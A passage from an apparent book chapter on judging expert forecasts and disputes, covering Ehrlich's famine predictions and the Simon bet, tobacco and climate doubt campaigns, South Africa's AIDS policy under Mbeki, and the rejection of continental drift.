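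Few of them predicted hundreds of millions of deaths by a fixed date. The biologist Barry Commoner thought faulty technology, not population, was the main threat to the environment. Ehrlich himself admitted that the 1967 harvest had given some agriculturists, especially in the US Department of Agriculture, "limited optimism". So the experts largely shared the worry but disagreed about the forecast. A layman who had heard that eminent scientists supported Ehrlich could easily have missed this disagreement.

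### Deaths, harvests and births

Estimates of famine deaths in the 1970s and 1980s vary a lot, especially for Bangladesh and Cambodia, but they total a few million. They aren't quite comparable with Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions", because he also counted malnourished people who died of disease. He cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year. Even the lower rate would produce 200 million deaths in twenty years, so his figure did not necessarily imply a new catastrophe.

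The world death rate is a clearer test of Ehrlich's forecast. He said it would rise substantially, but it fell from 12 per thousand in 1968 to about 10 in the mid-1980s and 8 in 2023. Undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37% of people around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

The main reason the forecast failed was the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice together with fertilizer, irrigation and pesticides. Ordinary wheat falls over when a lot of fertilizer makes its heads too heavy for its stalks. Borlaug's varieties had short, stiff stalks, so farmers could use far more fertilizer. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, roughly 10% a year, while its population grew by a little over 2% a year. Much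 of the increase in the harvest happened before Ehrlich's revised edition came out.

Caution about the new crops was still reasonable in 1970. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *It's a Revolution All Right*, an early report, found large gains in much of the Far East and the Punjab but signs that food output might have fallen elsewhere. The Nation's *Where Hunger Goes* notes that around some Indian villages the new methods wiped out the weeds that gave poor peasants most of their vitamin A. World Hunger Education Service's *India's Conquest of Famine* warns that India's harvests still depend on fertilizer from the Middle East. But the evidence in 1970 justified a forecast with a wide margin of error, whereas Ehrlich presented his as nearly certain.

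Falling fertility is often given as a second reason for the failure, but it came too late to explain why the famines of 1970–85 didn't happen. Ehrlich wrote that there was "no sign" of poor countries moving to smaller families, yet women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from about five in the late 1960s. At one doubling every 35 years, 3.5 billion people in 1968 would have become 3.5 × 2^(17/35), or 4.9 billion, by 1985, which is about what the population actually was. The world therefore fed roughly as many people as Ehrlich expected. Lower fertility made a difference later, as the same formula gives 11 billion people for 2026 and there are about 8.3 billion.

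### Whether the warning prevented the famine

A forecast of disaster can turn out false because people acted on it in time to prevent the disaster, and it would be unfair to count that against the forecaster. Governments did act on hunger after 1965, so this defence deserves careful consideration.

Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions would die in a famine "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". If he had predicted famine "unless we act", he could claim credit when people acted and the famine did not happen. But he said acting would not be enough, so if crash programmes averted the famine, his forecast was wrong.

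The timing also suggests that Ehrlich's warnings didn't prevent the famines he predicted. Borlaug had been breeding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and Indian farmers were planting his varieties before *The Population Bomb* appeared. Ehrlich's chief remedy was population control, but population grew through 1985 just as he had projected. Demsas (2026) writes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that India sterilized more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation. Even if each operation had prevented two births by 1985, India would have had only about 16 million fewer people, in a country of more than 600 million. In 1967 Ehrlich also advised the United States to stop sending food to India, which would have made famine more likely.

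The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* argues that the book created a climate of fear in which foundations and officials took up population control. The geographer Danny Dorling also holds that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged the sterilization campaign in India and the one-child policy in China. His *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) adds that it helped make contraception available around the world, which probably lowered birth rates in later decades. But India had run an official family-planning programme since the 1950s, so Ehrlich can hardly have been more than one influence among several on the sterilizations.

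A 1965 warning is a much better example of one that worked. Lester Brown, a young economist at the US Department of Agriculture, worked out on a visit to India that the harvest was failing and risked his career by telling Washington, according to The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine*. Climate Diplomacy's *U.S.-India*, a first-person account, lists some of the clues. Sales of diesel for irrigation pumps had nearly doubled, and an embassy official had cancelled his duck-hunting holiday because the lake was dry. After Brown's warning, the United States sent the huge wheat shipments that Ehrlich later mentioned. Nobody can say exactly how many people would have died without them, but the warning concerned a single harvest, and the grain directly supplied what was missing.

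### "Premature"

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, and his obituaries reopened the argument over his predictions. The *New York Times* said that they had "proved premature". *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) asked which of them were merely premature, given that England still exists and famine is now rare. In November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that, by Demsas's account, gave his most influential book a single paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She thought a scientific journal should have discussed why the predictions failed.

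Ehrlich did not think his forecasts had failed in any way that mattered. In 2009 he said *The Population Bomb* had been "way too optimistic". In June 2026 Population Connection, which he co-founded, printed his remark that the world had paid for its growth "with a credit card issued by the atmosphere". Climate change is a real consequence of feeding and supplying eight billion people, but one can believe that without thinking he was right about starvation.

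Some of the criticism is also poor. Dorling attacks Ehrlich's formula I = P × A × T, in which environmental impact (I) equals population times affluence (consumption per person) times a factor for technology. Dorling argues that because affluence is total consumption divided by population, population cancels out and has no effect on the result. The algebra is right, but if consumption per person stays the same, total consumption rises with population. A reader who already disliked Ehrlich might not think this through.

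### The bet with Julian Simon

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on his belief in scarcity. Simon argued that when a material runs short its price rises, and people then find more of it, use less, or switch to a substitute. He let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich, with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the basket cost more on 29 September 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would.

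All five metals became cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than 60%. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07, with no note, according to a radio report by Kestenbaum.

The result depended heavily on the dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. The 1980s were among the fifteen worst periods for him. Even RealClearMarkets, which calls him wicked, concedes that he would have done much better in the 1970s. The 61.6% is weaker evidence than 99 separate trials would give, because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years and so tend to have the same winner, and the data cover only about ten separate decades. Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) compares the metals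 decade by decade and finds a roughly even split.

Ritchie thinks the bet was a poor test of what the two men believed, since both were making claims about the long run. The long-run evidence favours Simon. The prices of the five metals have risen and fallen since 1900 without much overall trend, although the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. The bet was also an odd one for Ehrlich to take, because his famous forecast was about food.

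In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on environmental trends, and he refused it. In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead on the measurable indicators in the first ten years. Either Ehrlich or Simon could therefore have won a bet about the future of the planet, depending on the decade and the measures they agreed on.

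### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is often listed with *The Population Bomb* as a failed prophecy, but it is harder to judge. The team wrote a computer model for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and businessmen. The model linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its "standard run", which assumed no great change in policy, industry spends more and more to extract dwindling resources, until too little capital is left for factories and farms. Output and then population fall steeply during the twenty-first century.

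Reason describes *The Limits to Growth* as projecting "imminent economic collapse", but the book put the collapse later. Critics had a better case against its table of how long mineral reserves would last if use kept growing, which gave gold nine years and oil twenty. The book also gave figures for reserves five times as large, but readers remembered the shorter ones. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow when companies look for more. The Hoover Institution gives the example of iron ore. The world had reserves of 19 billion tons in 1950, mined 37.6 billion tons over the next fifty years, and had 140 billion tons left in 2000.

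Economists, including William Nordhaus, objected that the model left out most of the ways in which prices and inventions respond to scarcity. Its defenders cite later comparisons with real data. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared thirty years of statistics with three of the scenarios and found that the standard run was the closest. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared newer figures with four scenarios from a later version of the model. The two that fitted best were one that ends in collapse and one in which technology limits the damage to a moderate decline.

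These comparisons show that the model was not silly, but they can't show that collapse is coming. The scenarios with and without a collapse follow similar paths for their first several decades and separate only around now, so we can't use figures up to 2020 to tell which one we are in.

### Dates that passed

In *The Jupiter Effect* (1974), John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann, who both had doctorates in astrophysics, pointed out that the planets would gather on one side of the Sun in 1982. They suggested that the planets' pull would disturb the Sun, that the resulting solar activity would slightly alter the Earth's rotation, and that this change might set off a great earthquake on California's San Andreas fault. The first step is weak, though each one sounds like physics. Jupiter is among the planets with the strongest tidal pull on the Sun, and by a rough calculation it raises a tide there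 of less than a millimetre. Other astronomers rejected the idea, Gribbin withdrew it in 1980, and 1982 passed without the earthquake.

Iben Browning, a climate consultant with a doctorate in zoology, forecast a 50% chance of a major earthquake on the New Madrid fault, in the central United States, within a couple of days of 3 December 1990, when tidal forces would be unusually strong. Almost no seismologists supported him, and in October a panel of earthquake scientists reported that his method did no better than guessing. But one geophysicist, who ran a university earthquake centre in Missouri, took him seriously, and newspapers widely quoted that geophysicist. Schools closed in several states and reporters gathered in the town of New Madrid, but no major earthquake occurred.

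The Kuwait forecast came from much better qualified people. In January 1991, before the Gulf War's ground fighting, Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco warned that smoke from burning oil wells might change the weather far from Kuwait. They had worked together on the theory that soot from a nuclear war would chill the planet. Sunlight heats sooty smoke and makes it rise. If the smoke reached the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it could stay there for months and damage harvests in Asia.

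Iraqi troops set more than 600 oil wells on fire. The smoke sometimes made noon in Kuwait as dark as night and cooled the Gulf region by several degrees, but most of it stayed below about five kilometres and rain soon removed it. Other specialists had doubted Sagan's forecast, and while the fires were still burning, a British Meteorological Office team calculated that serious effects would be limited to the region. Sagan later listed the warning among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

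### Failed and untestable forecasts

All three forecasts predicted an event anyone could observe at a stated time, which made them easy to refute. Browning's was less so, because he gave the earthquake only a 50% chance. His miss should lower his credibility by a factor of only about two, relative to someone who thought an earthquake that week almost impossible. The same goes for Ehrlich's remark that he would "take even money" that England would not exist in 2000. Missing ten independent predictions of that kind would lower a forecaster's credibility by a factor of about a thousand.

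A forecast is untestable when no result at any particular time could count against it. After losing the bet, Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says that things are going fine as he passes the tenth floor. The comparison assumes that a crash is coming, which was the question in dispute. In a column on the bet, Meadows quotes Ehrlich as still expecting metal prices to rise "eventually", a forecast that can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline. Calling the famine forecast premature also makes it untestable, unless the person who says so gives a new date.

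Untestable claims can still be true. The human population certainly cannot double every 35 years for ever, and a decade without famine is no evidence that it can. A missed date also doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, and scientists' forecasts about the ozone layer and the climate have held up well. But a missed date does show how much confidence the author's method deserved, as Gribbin and Sagan concluded about their own work. Ehrlich said only, in an interview with the Stanford Woods Institute, that he would now give some things in *The Population Bomb* "different emphasis".

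## Campaigns to cast doubt on real dangers

Paul Ehrlich frightened readers with famines that never came, but other authors have reassured people about real dangers. Some believed what they wrote, and some worked for the companies that sold the dangerous product. When companies organise to make a well-supported finding look unsettled, usually to delay regulation, historians call it manufactured doubt. American cigarette makers left the fullest record of how it works, because lawsuits forced them to open their files.

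### The cigarette makers' method

In the early 1950s, British and American researchers found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice, the heads of the tobacco companies met in New York with a public-relations firm. A few weeks later they published a full-page "Frank Statement" in hundreds of newspapers, promising to help pay for research into whether smoking harmed health.

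Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954. It offered well-paid work to scientists willing to question the evidence against smoking, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. Its scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, already believed that cancer was mainly hereditary, so the companies didn't need to change his opinion.

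Much of the research that tobacco companies paid for was real science. A later programme at R. J. Reynolds supported Stanley Prusiner, who went on to win a Nobel Prize for his work on infectious proteins called prions. But good studies of genes, viruses and stress also helped the industry, because they made smoking look like only one of many possible causes of disease. Company lawyers picked some of the projects. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a JAMA study of internal industry documents, found that scientific merit played little part in their choices.

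Some of the arguments for doubt were very good. R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics and a paid consultant to the British tobacco industry, pointed out that a gene might make people want to smoke and also make them prone to cancer. Smokers would then get more cancer even if smoking did not cause it, an argument most non-experts could not have answered.

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield, a government statistician, and his colleagues answered the claim that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer by working out how common the gene would have to be. Smokers were getting lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers. If smoking were harmless and only people with the gene got the disease, the gene would have to be about nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, for example, about 90% of smokers would need to have it. If people without the gene sometimes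 got the disease as well, the gap would have to be even wider. Nobody had found a gene that came close to this difference between smokers and non-smokers.

By then the industry had little hope of winning the scientific argument, but it only needed to keep the public in doubt. In 1969 someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson proposed putting editorial text in cigarette advertisements. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the proposal's most famous line, "Doubt is our product". The proposal described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind linking smoking to disease, and as a means of "establishing a controversy". A smoker who thought the experts disagreed could keep smoking without believing that cigarettes were safe.

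In 1972 Fred Panzer wrote a memo to the president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, where he worked in public relations. He said that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch also quotes him on the last part of the strategy, which was to call for objective research as the only way to settle the question. More research is always possible, and the companies never named a result that would satisfy them, so they could keep asking for it indefinitely.

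The tobacco industry later reversed its argument. The Stanford historian Robert Proctor said in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) that companies facing ruinous lawsuits claimed everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so anyone who took it up in 1962 and later got lung cancer had only himself to blame.

The public can read these memos largely because of a leak. In May 1994 an anonymous source using the name "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, according to the University of California Press' *The Cigarette Papers*. An archive at his university now holds 14 million industry documents. Relying on files that became public creates another selection effect, because a company whose files stayed closed would look like an honest sceptic. The papers are much better evidence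 of what the companies intended than of how many smokers they persuaded.

### *Merchants of Doubt* and its critics

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced what happened to the method and found that a few prominent American physicists questioned one environmental or medical danger after another. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran the Reynolds research programme and later became a leading opponent of action on climate change. Fred Singer disputed the evidence on second-hand smoke, the ozone layer and climate. These men had done distinguished work, but mostly in other fields. Oreskes and Conway think they acted less for money than from a Cold War fear that environmental regulation would lead to socialism.

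Some critics dispute particular charges in the book. It accuses the physicist William Nierenberg of playing down climate change in an Academy report he oversaw in 1983. His son Nicolas and two co-authors went through the archives and argued that the report reflected what its committee and many other scientists thought at the time. Nicolas was not neutral, but anyone can check the documents they cited.

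Accounts of these campaigns can also overstate the influence of a handful of physicists. Politicians had plenty of other reasons to avoid making fuel more expensive. In 1987, governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer even though Singer and others were still contesting the science.

The idea of manufactured doubt is also easy to misuse, and people now accuse AI companies of manufacturing both doubt and fear. A bad motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and Fisher's gene hypothesis needed an answer whoever was paying him. But funding does affect how much a reader should learn from finding an argument convincing. A company that can afford to commission a persuasive case will do so whether or not its product is safe, so by Alexander's reasoning about Bayes, finding the case convincing should barely change the reader's view of the product's safety.

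### Climate

The campaign against action on climate change also relied on making specialists look divided. In 1998 Seitz wrote the covering letter for a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The National Academy publicly disowned the petition, which came with an article laid out like a paper in the Academy's own journal. More than 31,000 Americans eventually signed, but anyone with a degree in a science, engineering or medicine was eligible. The signatories were about 0.3% of the well over ten million Americans who qualified, and few of them were climate scientists.

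*The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film shown on Britain's Channel 4 in 2007, made a better argument. Antarctic ice cores show that at the end of past ice ages, temperatures began to rise several centuries before carbon dioxide did. The film concluded that carbon dioxide can't be driving the climate. The premise is largely right, and a viewer who checked it would have found scientific papers that supported it. To see the mistake, the viewer would have needed to know that slow changes in the Earth's orbit started those warmings, and that the warmer oceans then released carbon dioxide, which caused further warming. Carbon dioxide can also start a warming, as it does when people burn coal. The oceanographer Carl Wunsch, who appeared in the film, complained that it had misrepresented him, and the broadcasting regulator partly upheld his complaint.

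In 2015 journalists found memos showing that the oil company Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) compared the projections that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average the scientists predicted warming of 0.2°C a decade, about the same as university and government researchers did. They also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age.

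In public the company emphasised uncertainty, as in a 2000 newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil has said in its defence that its scientists published much of their work in journals, and that many of the earlier advertisements were Mobil's, from before the two companies merged in 1999. Both points weaken the claim that one firm hid what it knew. But the 2000 advertisement came after the merger, and few of the people who saw it would have read the journals.

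A non-expert can learn something from Exxon's climate forecasts without understanding a climate model. The company would have preferred a forecast of little warming, but its scientists reached the same answer as other climate scientists.

### The Energy Department's review

On 29 July 2025 the United States government itself published a case for doubting the dangers of climate change, the Department of Energy's *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Five long-standing critics of mainstream climate science, four scientists and an economist, wrote it as members of a Climate Working Group. On the same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to revoke its 2009 "endangerment finding", the ruling that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, on which federal limits on emissions depend.

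More than 85 climate experts wrote a reply of over 400 pages during the department's 30-day comment period. Dessler and Kopp (2025) summarised it in *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. Many of the errors they list are omissions, and what the working group did say is often true. It was right that the number of hurricanes reaching the United States shows no trend, but it left out the evidence that hurricanes are becoming stronger and wetter. To argue that climate models exaggerate warming, it pointed to the Corn Belt, a farming region that covers less than 1% of the planet and where changes in land use have offset much of the warming. Across the Northern Hemisphere, the models are as likely to underestimate warming as to overestimate it.

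The group also wrote that there was "no obvious acceleration" in sea-level rise, without offering a statistical test. According to Dessler and Kopp, the rate more than doubled, from 0.08 inches a year in 1992 to 0.18 in 2024.

An untrained reader could have noticed one sign of trouble. Nearly 11% of the citations were to the authors' own work, compared with 2.4% in the equivalent volume by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. This doesn't prove error, since a small group of specialists will naturally cite themselves more than hundreds of authors do.

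The misuse Benjamin Santer alleges is harder to excuse. He had helped to identify the pattern that distinguishes greenhouse warming from other kinds. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the layer above it, whereas a brighter Sun would tend to warm both. Santer said that the working group had cited his research to support the opposite conclusion, and he and three colleagues published a rebuttal in 2026, according to SciTechDaily's *Leading Climate Scientist Rebuts “Factually Incorrect” US Government Climate Claims* (2026).

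DeSmog's *Scores of Climate Experts Condemn Trump Climate Report as 'Junk Science'* reports that Judith Curry, one of the five authors, called the experts' reply a "laudable effort" but said that, after skimming it, she saw nothing that would change the group's conclusions. A department spokesperson told Inside Climate News that the department's researchers had reviewed the report internally and that the comment period opened it to wider review.

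Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued. A 1972 law requires committees that advise the government to meet in public and keep open records, and the working group had met in secret at least 18 times. The department argued that the law did not apply because the group's five members had only exchanged information with an official. Judge William Young ruled on 30 January 2026 that the department had broken the law, according to TribLive's *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he also dismissed the claims against the EPA and accepted that releasing the records had repaired the harm. His judgment was about secrecy and did not settle any scientific question.

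In February the EPA revoked the endangerment finding anyway. RealClimate's *EPA’s final ruling on CO2* (2026), a post on a blog by climate scientists, quotes the agency as saying it was not relying on the working group's report "for any aspect of this final action". The agency argued instead that recent Supreme Court decisions had changed how it should read the law. Opponents have challenged the repeal in court. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the repeal while one of those cases continues.

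John Cook, who studies climate misinformation, told Michigan Public (2025) that the report's purpose was to delay action. The report's timing fits that claim, but its authors had held these views for years, and the repeal went ahead without their report. In November, Dessler (2026) wrote in *The Fix Is Still In* that one of them had told him a revised version exists.

### Duesberg, Mullis and the cause of AIDS

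Doubt about the cause of AIDS came from an expert and did not have to be manufactured. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, was an authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. From 1987 he argued that HIV is harmless.

Duesberg's argument started from facts that most researchers accepted. Patients had antibodies to HIV, which usually means that the body has a virus under control. Tests found the virus active in fewer than one in ten thousand of the immune cells it was supposed to destroy, and the body replaces cells much faster than they would be lost at that level of infection. AIDS appeared about ten years after infection, whereas most viruses make people ill within weeks. In America and Europe, it stayed largely among gay men and people who injected drugs. Duesberg concluded that heavy drug use caused AIDS, and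 he later also blamed AZT, the first medicine for the disease. He thought that African AIDS was a new name for old diseases of poverty.

Kary Mullis, who won the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for inventing a way to copy DNA, wrote the foreword to Duesberg's *Inventing the AIDS Virus* (1996). Mullis said he had once needed a reference for the statement that HIV causes AIDS, and that nobody he asked could name the paper that proved it. He took this as a sign that there was no proof, but there was no single paper because the evidence was spread over many studies.

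Some of the clearest evidence against Peter Duesberg's claim that HIV does not cause AIDS came from British people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly. Some had caught HIV from the clotting products they injected and others had not. Duesberg thought the products themselves were damaging their immune systems. In 1995 Sarah Darby and her colleagues reported that patients with severe haemophilia but without HIV had died at a steady rate of about 8 per thousand each year, while the rate among those with HIV had risen to 81 per thousand by 1991–92. Neither drug use nor the clotting products can easily explain a tenfold difference between patients with the same disease and much the same treatment.

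That year, other researchers also solved the puzzle of the missing virus. They gave patients a drug that blocked HIV and measured how fast the virus disappeared from the blood. They found that the body produced and cleared hundreds of millions of virus particles every day, and that infected cells lived for only about two days. Although few cells are infected at any one moment, a great many die over the years. Even a specialist could not have given Duesberg this answer in 1987.

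### President Mbeki's policy

Thabo Mbeki, who became president of South Africa in 1999, was a trained economist who liked to read the sources himself. That year campaigners were pressing him to provide AZT to pregnant women with HIV. An American and French trial had found that the drug cut the share of babies infected from about 26% to 8%. Mbeki said AZT was toxic and the government would not supply it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, which cast doubt on every drug that targets the virus.

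In 2000 he appointed an advisory panel that included Duesberg and other dissenters alongside mainstream AIDS researchers. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that the evidence that HIV causes AIDS was clear. The panel's report gave two incompatible sets of recommendations. A manufacturer had offered the government five years of free nevirapine, a drug that needs only one dose for the mother and one for the baby. The government restricted its use until the country's highest court ordered it to expand the programme in 2002. The government also obstructed a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal from the Global Fund, an international body that pays for AIDS treatment. The public health system began providing antiretroviral drugs, which suppress HIV, in 2004.

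In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) calculated how many lives were lost because the government treated fewer AIDS patients than it reasonably could have. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients the government could reasonably have treated and the share it did treat. They assumed that treatment could have reached 5% of those who needed it in 2000 and 50% in 2005. In 2005, 320,000 people died and the government treated 23% of those who needed it, so the gap was 27 percentage points, or 86,400 lives. The total for the six years is about 334,000 lives, or 2.2 million years of life at an average of 6.7 extra years per patient.

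They made a similar calculation for babies. They assumed 60,000 mother-to-child infections a year and that nevirapine would prevent 47% of them. By their estimate, a programme that reached 55% of infected mothers by 2005 would have prevented about 35,000 babies from being infected.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that South Africa could have reached 50% of patients. At 40%, the number of lives lost falls to 226,800, and at 70% it rises to 503,300. The assumed 50% is well below Botswana's 85% and Namibia's 71%, but both countries have far fewer people, and building clinics for millions of patients may be harder. Most of the patients counted as "lives lost" would have gained years from treatment rather than a normal lifespan.

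The economist Nicoli Nattrass separately estimated how many deaths could have been prevented if the whole country had followed the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy. Her figure was 343,000 between 1999 and 2007, according to AIDSTruth, a campaign site. It may be somewhat high because the Western Cape is richer than most of South Africa. A later modeling study, *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, estimated that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths from 2000 to 2014 and could have prevented 2.2 million if the country had moved quickly. The difference of 480,000 includes deaths after Mbeki left office in 2008. The exact toll is uncertain, but all of these estimates are in the hundreds of thousands.

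### Suspending judgment

Mbeki would have avoided this disaster if he had followed the refusal rule and kept to the expert consensus. He only had to notice that almost every specialist rejected Duesberg's view, not refute it himself. In the same way, a smoker in 1970 could have believed the doctors while admitting that he had no answer to Fisher.

Someone who accepts that smoking causes cancer, then hears two convincing sides and decides that nobody knows, has broken the rule, though he might think he is following it. He has changed his mind because of an argument he couldn't refute, and he now has the doubt that Brown & Williamson wanted him to have.

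Suspending judgment about a danger doesn't justify carrying on as before. Suppose a smoker thinks there is a 50% chance that cigarettes multiply his risk of lung cancer by nine and a 50% chance that they do nothing. His expected risk is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1, or five times a non-smoker's. The campaign works on him only if he treats "not proven" as "safe". Mbeki's panel had a similar effect. While it argued, most pregnant women with HIV went without the drugs.

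Readers who want to follow the consensus first have to find out what it is, and these campaigns try to make that difficult. They often look for an official assessment, but the Energy Department's review was also an official document. Readers could have learned more by asking how many specialists wrote it, how they were chosen and who checked their work. An IPCC report has hundreds of authors and goes through several rounds of outside review.

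None of these checks would have helped a smoker in January 1954, when the "Frank Statement" appeared. The evidence against cigarettes was already strong, but Britain's Medical Research Council did not announce that smoking causes lung cancer until 1957, and the US Surgeon General's report came out in 1964. A smoker who thought cigarettes were harmless and followed the refusal rule would have kept that belief.

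## Rejected theories and warnings that proved right

The smoker who asked the experts in January 1954 was a few years too early to get a correct answer. An American who asked geologists around 1930 whether the continents had moved would have waited more than thirty years for the right answer. Cases like these are needed to balance the record, because Velikovsky's and Hancock's well-known theories failed.

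### Wegener's moving continents

At the start of the twentieth century, geologists were puzzled that some extinct plants and animals, and some rock formations, were strikingly alike on continents now separated by oceans. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess proposed that a huge southern continent had once joined these lands, and that parts of it had collapsed to become ocean floor as the hot young Earth cooled and shrank.

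By the 1920s this explanation had failed, as Naomi Oreskes describes in *Continental Drift*. The folded rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians would have required an impossible amount of shrinking. Physicists had found that radioactivity heats the Earth from within, so it might not be cooling much at all. Gravity measurements also showed that continents float on denser rock, and a floating continent can't simply sink.

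The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. His theory fitted the fossils, the gravity measurements and the matching coastlines on either side of the Atlantic. It also explained why some places show traces of a climate unlike their present one.

### Why American geologists rejected it

Textbooks usually say that geologists rejected continental drift because Wegener had no credible account of what moved the continents, according to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*. He appealed to the Earth's rotation and the tides, but Scientus' *Wegener Continental Drift* notes that both forces are orders of magnitude too weak. Oreskes thinks the textbook explanation is wrong, because other scientists had better ideas. Scandinavia is still rising after losing the weight of its Ice Age glaciers, so the rock underneath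 must be able to flow slowly. The British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that radioactive heat keeps this rock circulating, and that the rock carries the continents along as it moves from the ocean ridges to the deep trenches. This is close to the modern view. Many geologists read Holmes, but most American geologists remained opposed to drift.

Oreskes traces their opposition to methods that had worked well for them. American surveyors had predicted the pull of gravity across the United States very precisely by assuming that mountains stand high because their rock is lighter, not because the crust beneath them is thicker. Drifting continents would squeeze and thicken the crust, so drift seemed to contradict this assumption. Geologists also reconstructed ancient climates by assuming that the present is a guide to the past, and moving continents would make those reconstructions much harder.

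American geologists also disliked Wegener's way of arguing. They believed in weighing several explanations against the observations, but he seemed to have started with a grand theory and then looked for evidence in every field. The same criticism would have been fair of Velikovsky, so a reader who judged the two men by their style of argument would have rejected both.

Historians disagree about how far to excuse the Americans for rejecting continental drift. Newman argues in *American Intransigence* (1995) that the critics' papers at a 1926 symposium were not strong enough to justify the rejection. In *Styles of Thought* (2019), Pellegrini quotes Newman's blunter explanation, "American chauvinism and recalcitrance".

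The Americans' answer to the fossils was weak. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had once linked the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for most of these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. Most of Schuchert and Willis's fellow specialists accepted this circular reasoning, the same kind that Velikovsky later used against specialists.

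### The stripes on the seafloor

In the 1950s British physicists studying magnetism in old rocks found that the rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. Either the poles or the continents had shifted, and by the end of the decade a comparison of India with Australia suggested that the continents had. Harry Hess, the Princeton geologist who had been courteous to Velikovsky, then revived Holmes's idea of circulating rock. He suggested that new seafloor forms at the ocean ridges, spreads outwards and sinks at the trenches.

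Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and Lawrence Morley in Canada, independently saw how to test this. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field has reversed many times. If the seafloor spreads from a ridge, it should carry parallel stripes magnetised in alternate directions, with the same pattern on both sides and widths that match the times between reversals. The field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, so if the seafloor moves three centimetres a year on each side, the newest stripe should reach about 23 kilometres from the ridge.

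By 1966 scientists had found the stripes, partly in magnetic surveys that the US Navy had funded for other reasons. The pattern is very hard to explain unless the seafloor spreads, so the discovery changed opinion much more than another list of matching fossils could have. Within two years geologists had a worldwide theory of moving plates. Instruments have since measured the movement directly, as Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* points out.

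### What to think in 1930

A sensible non-expert in 1930 would have had no decisive test, such as the magnetic stripes on the seafloor. He could have seen on any globe the matching coastlines that Wegener pointed to, and he would have known that most American geologists thought continental drift was bad science.

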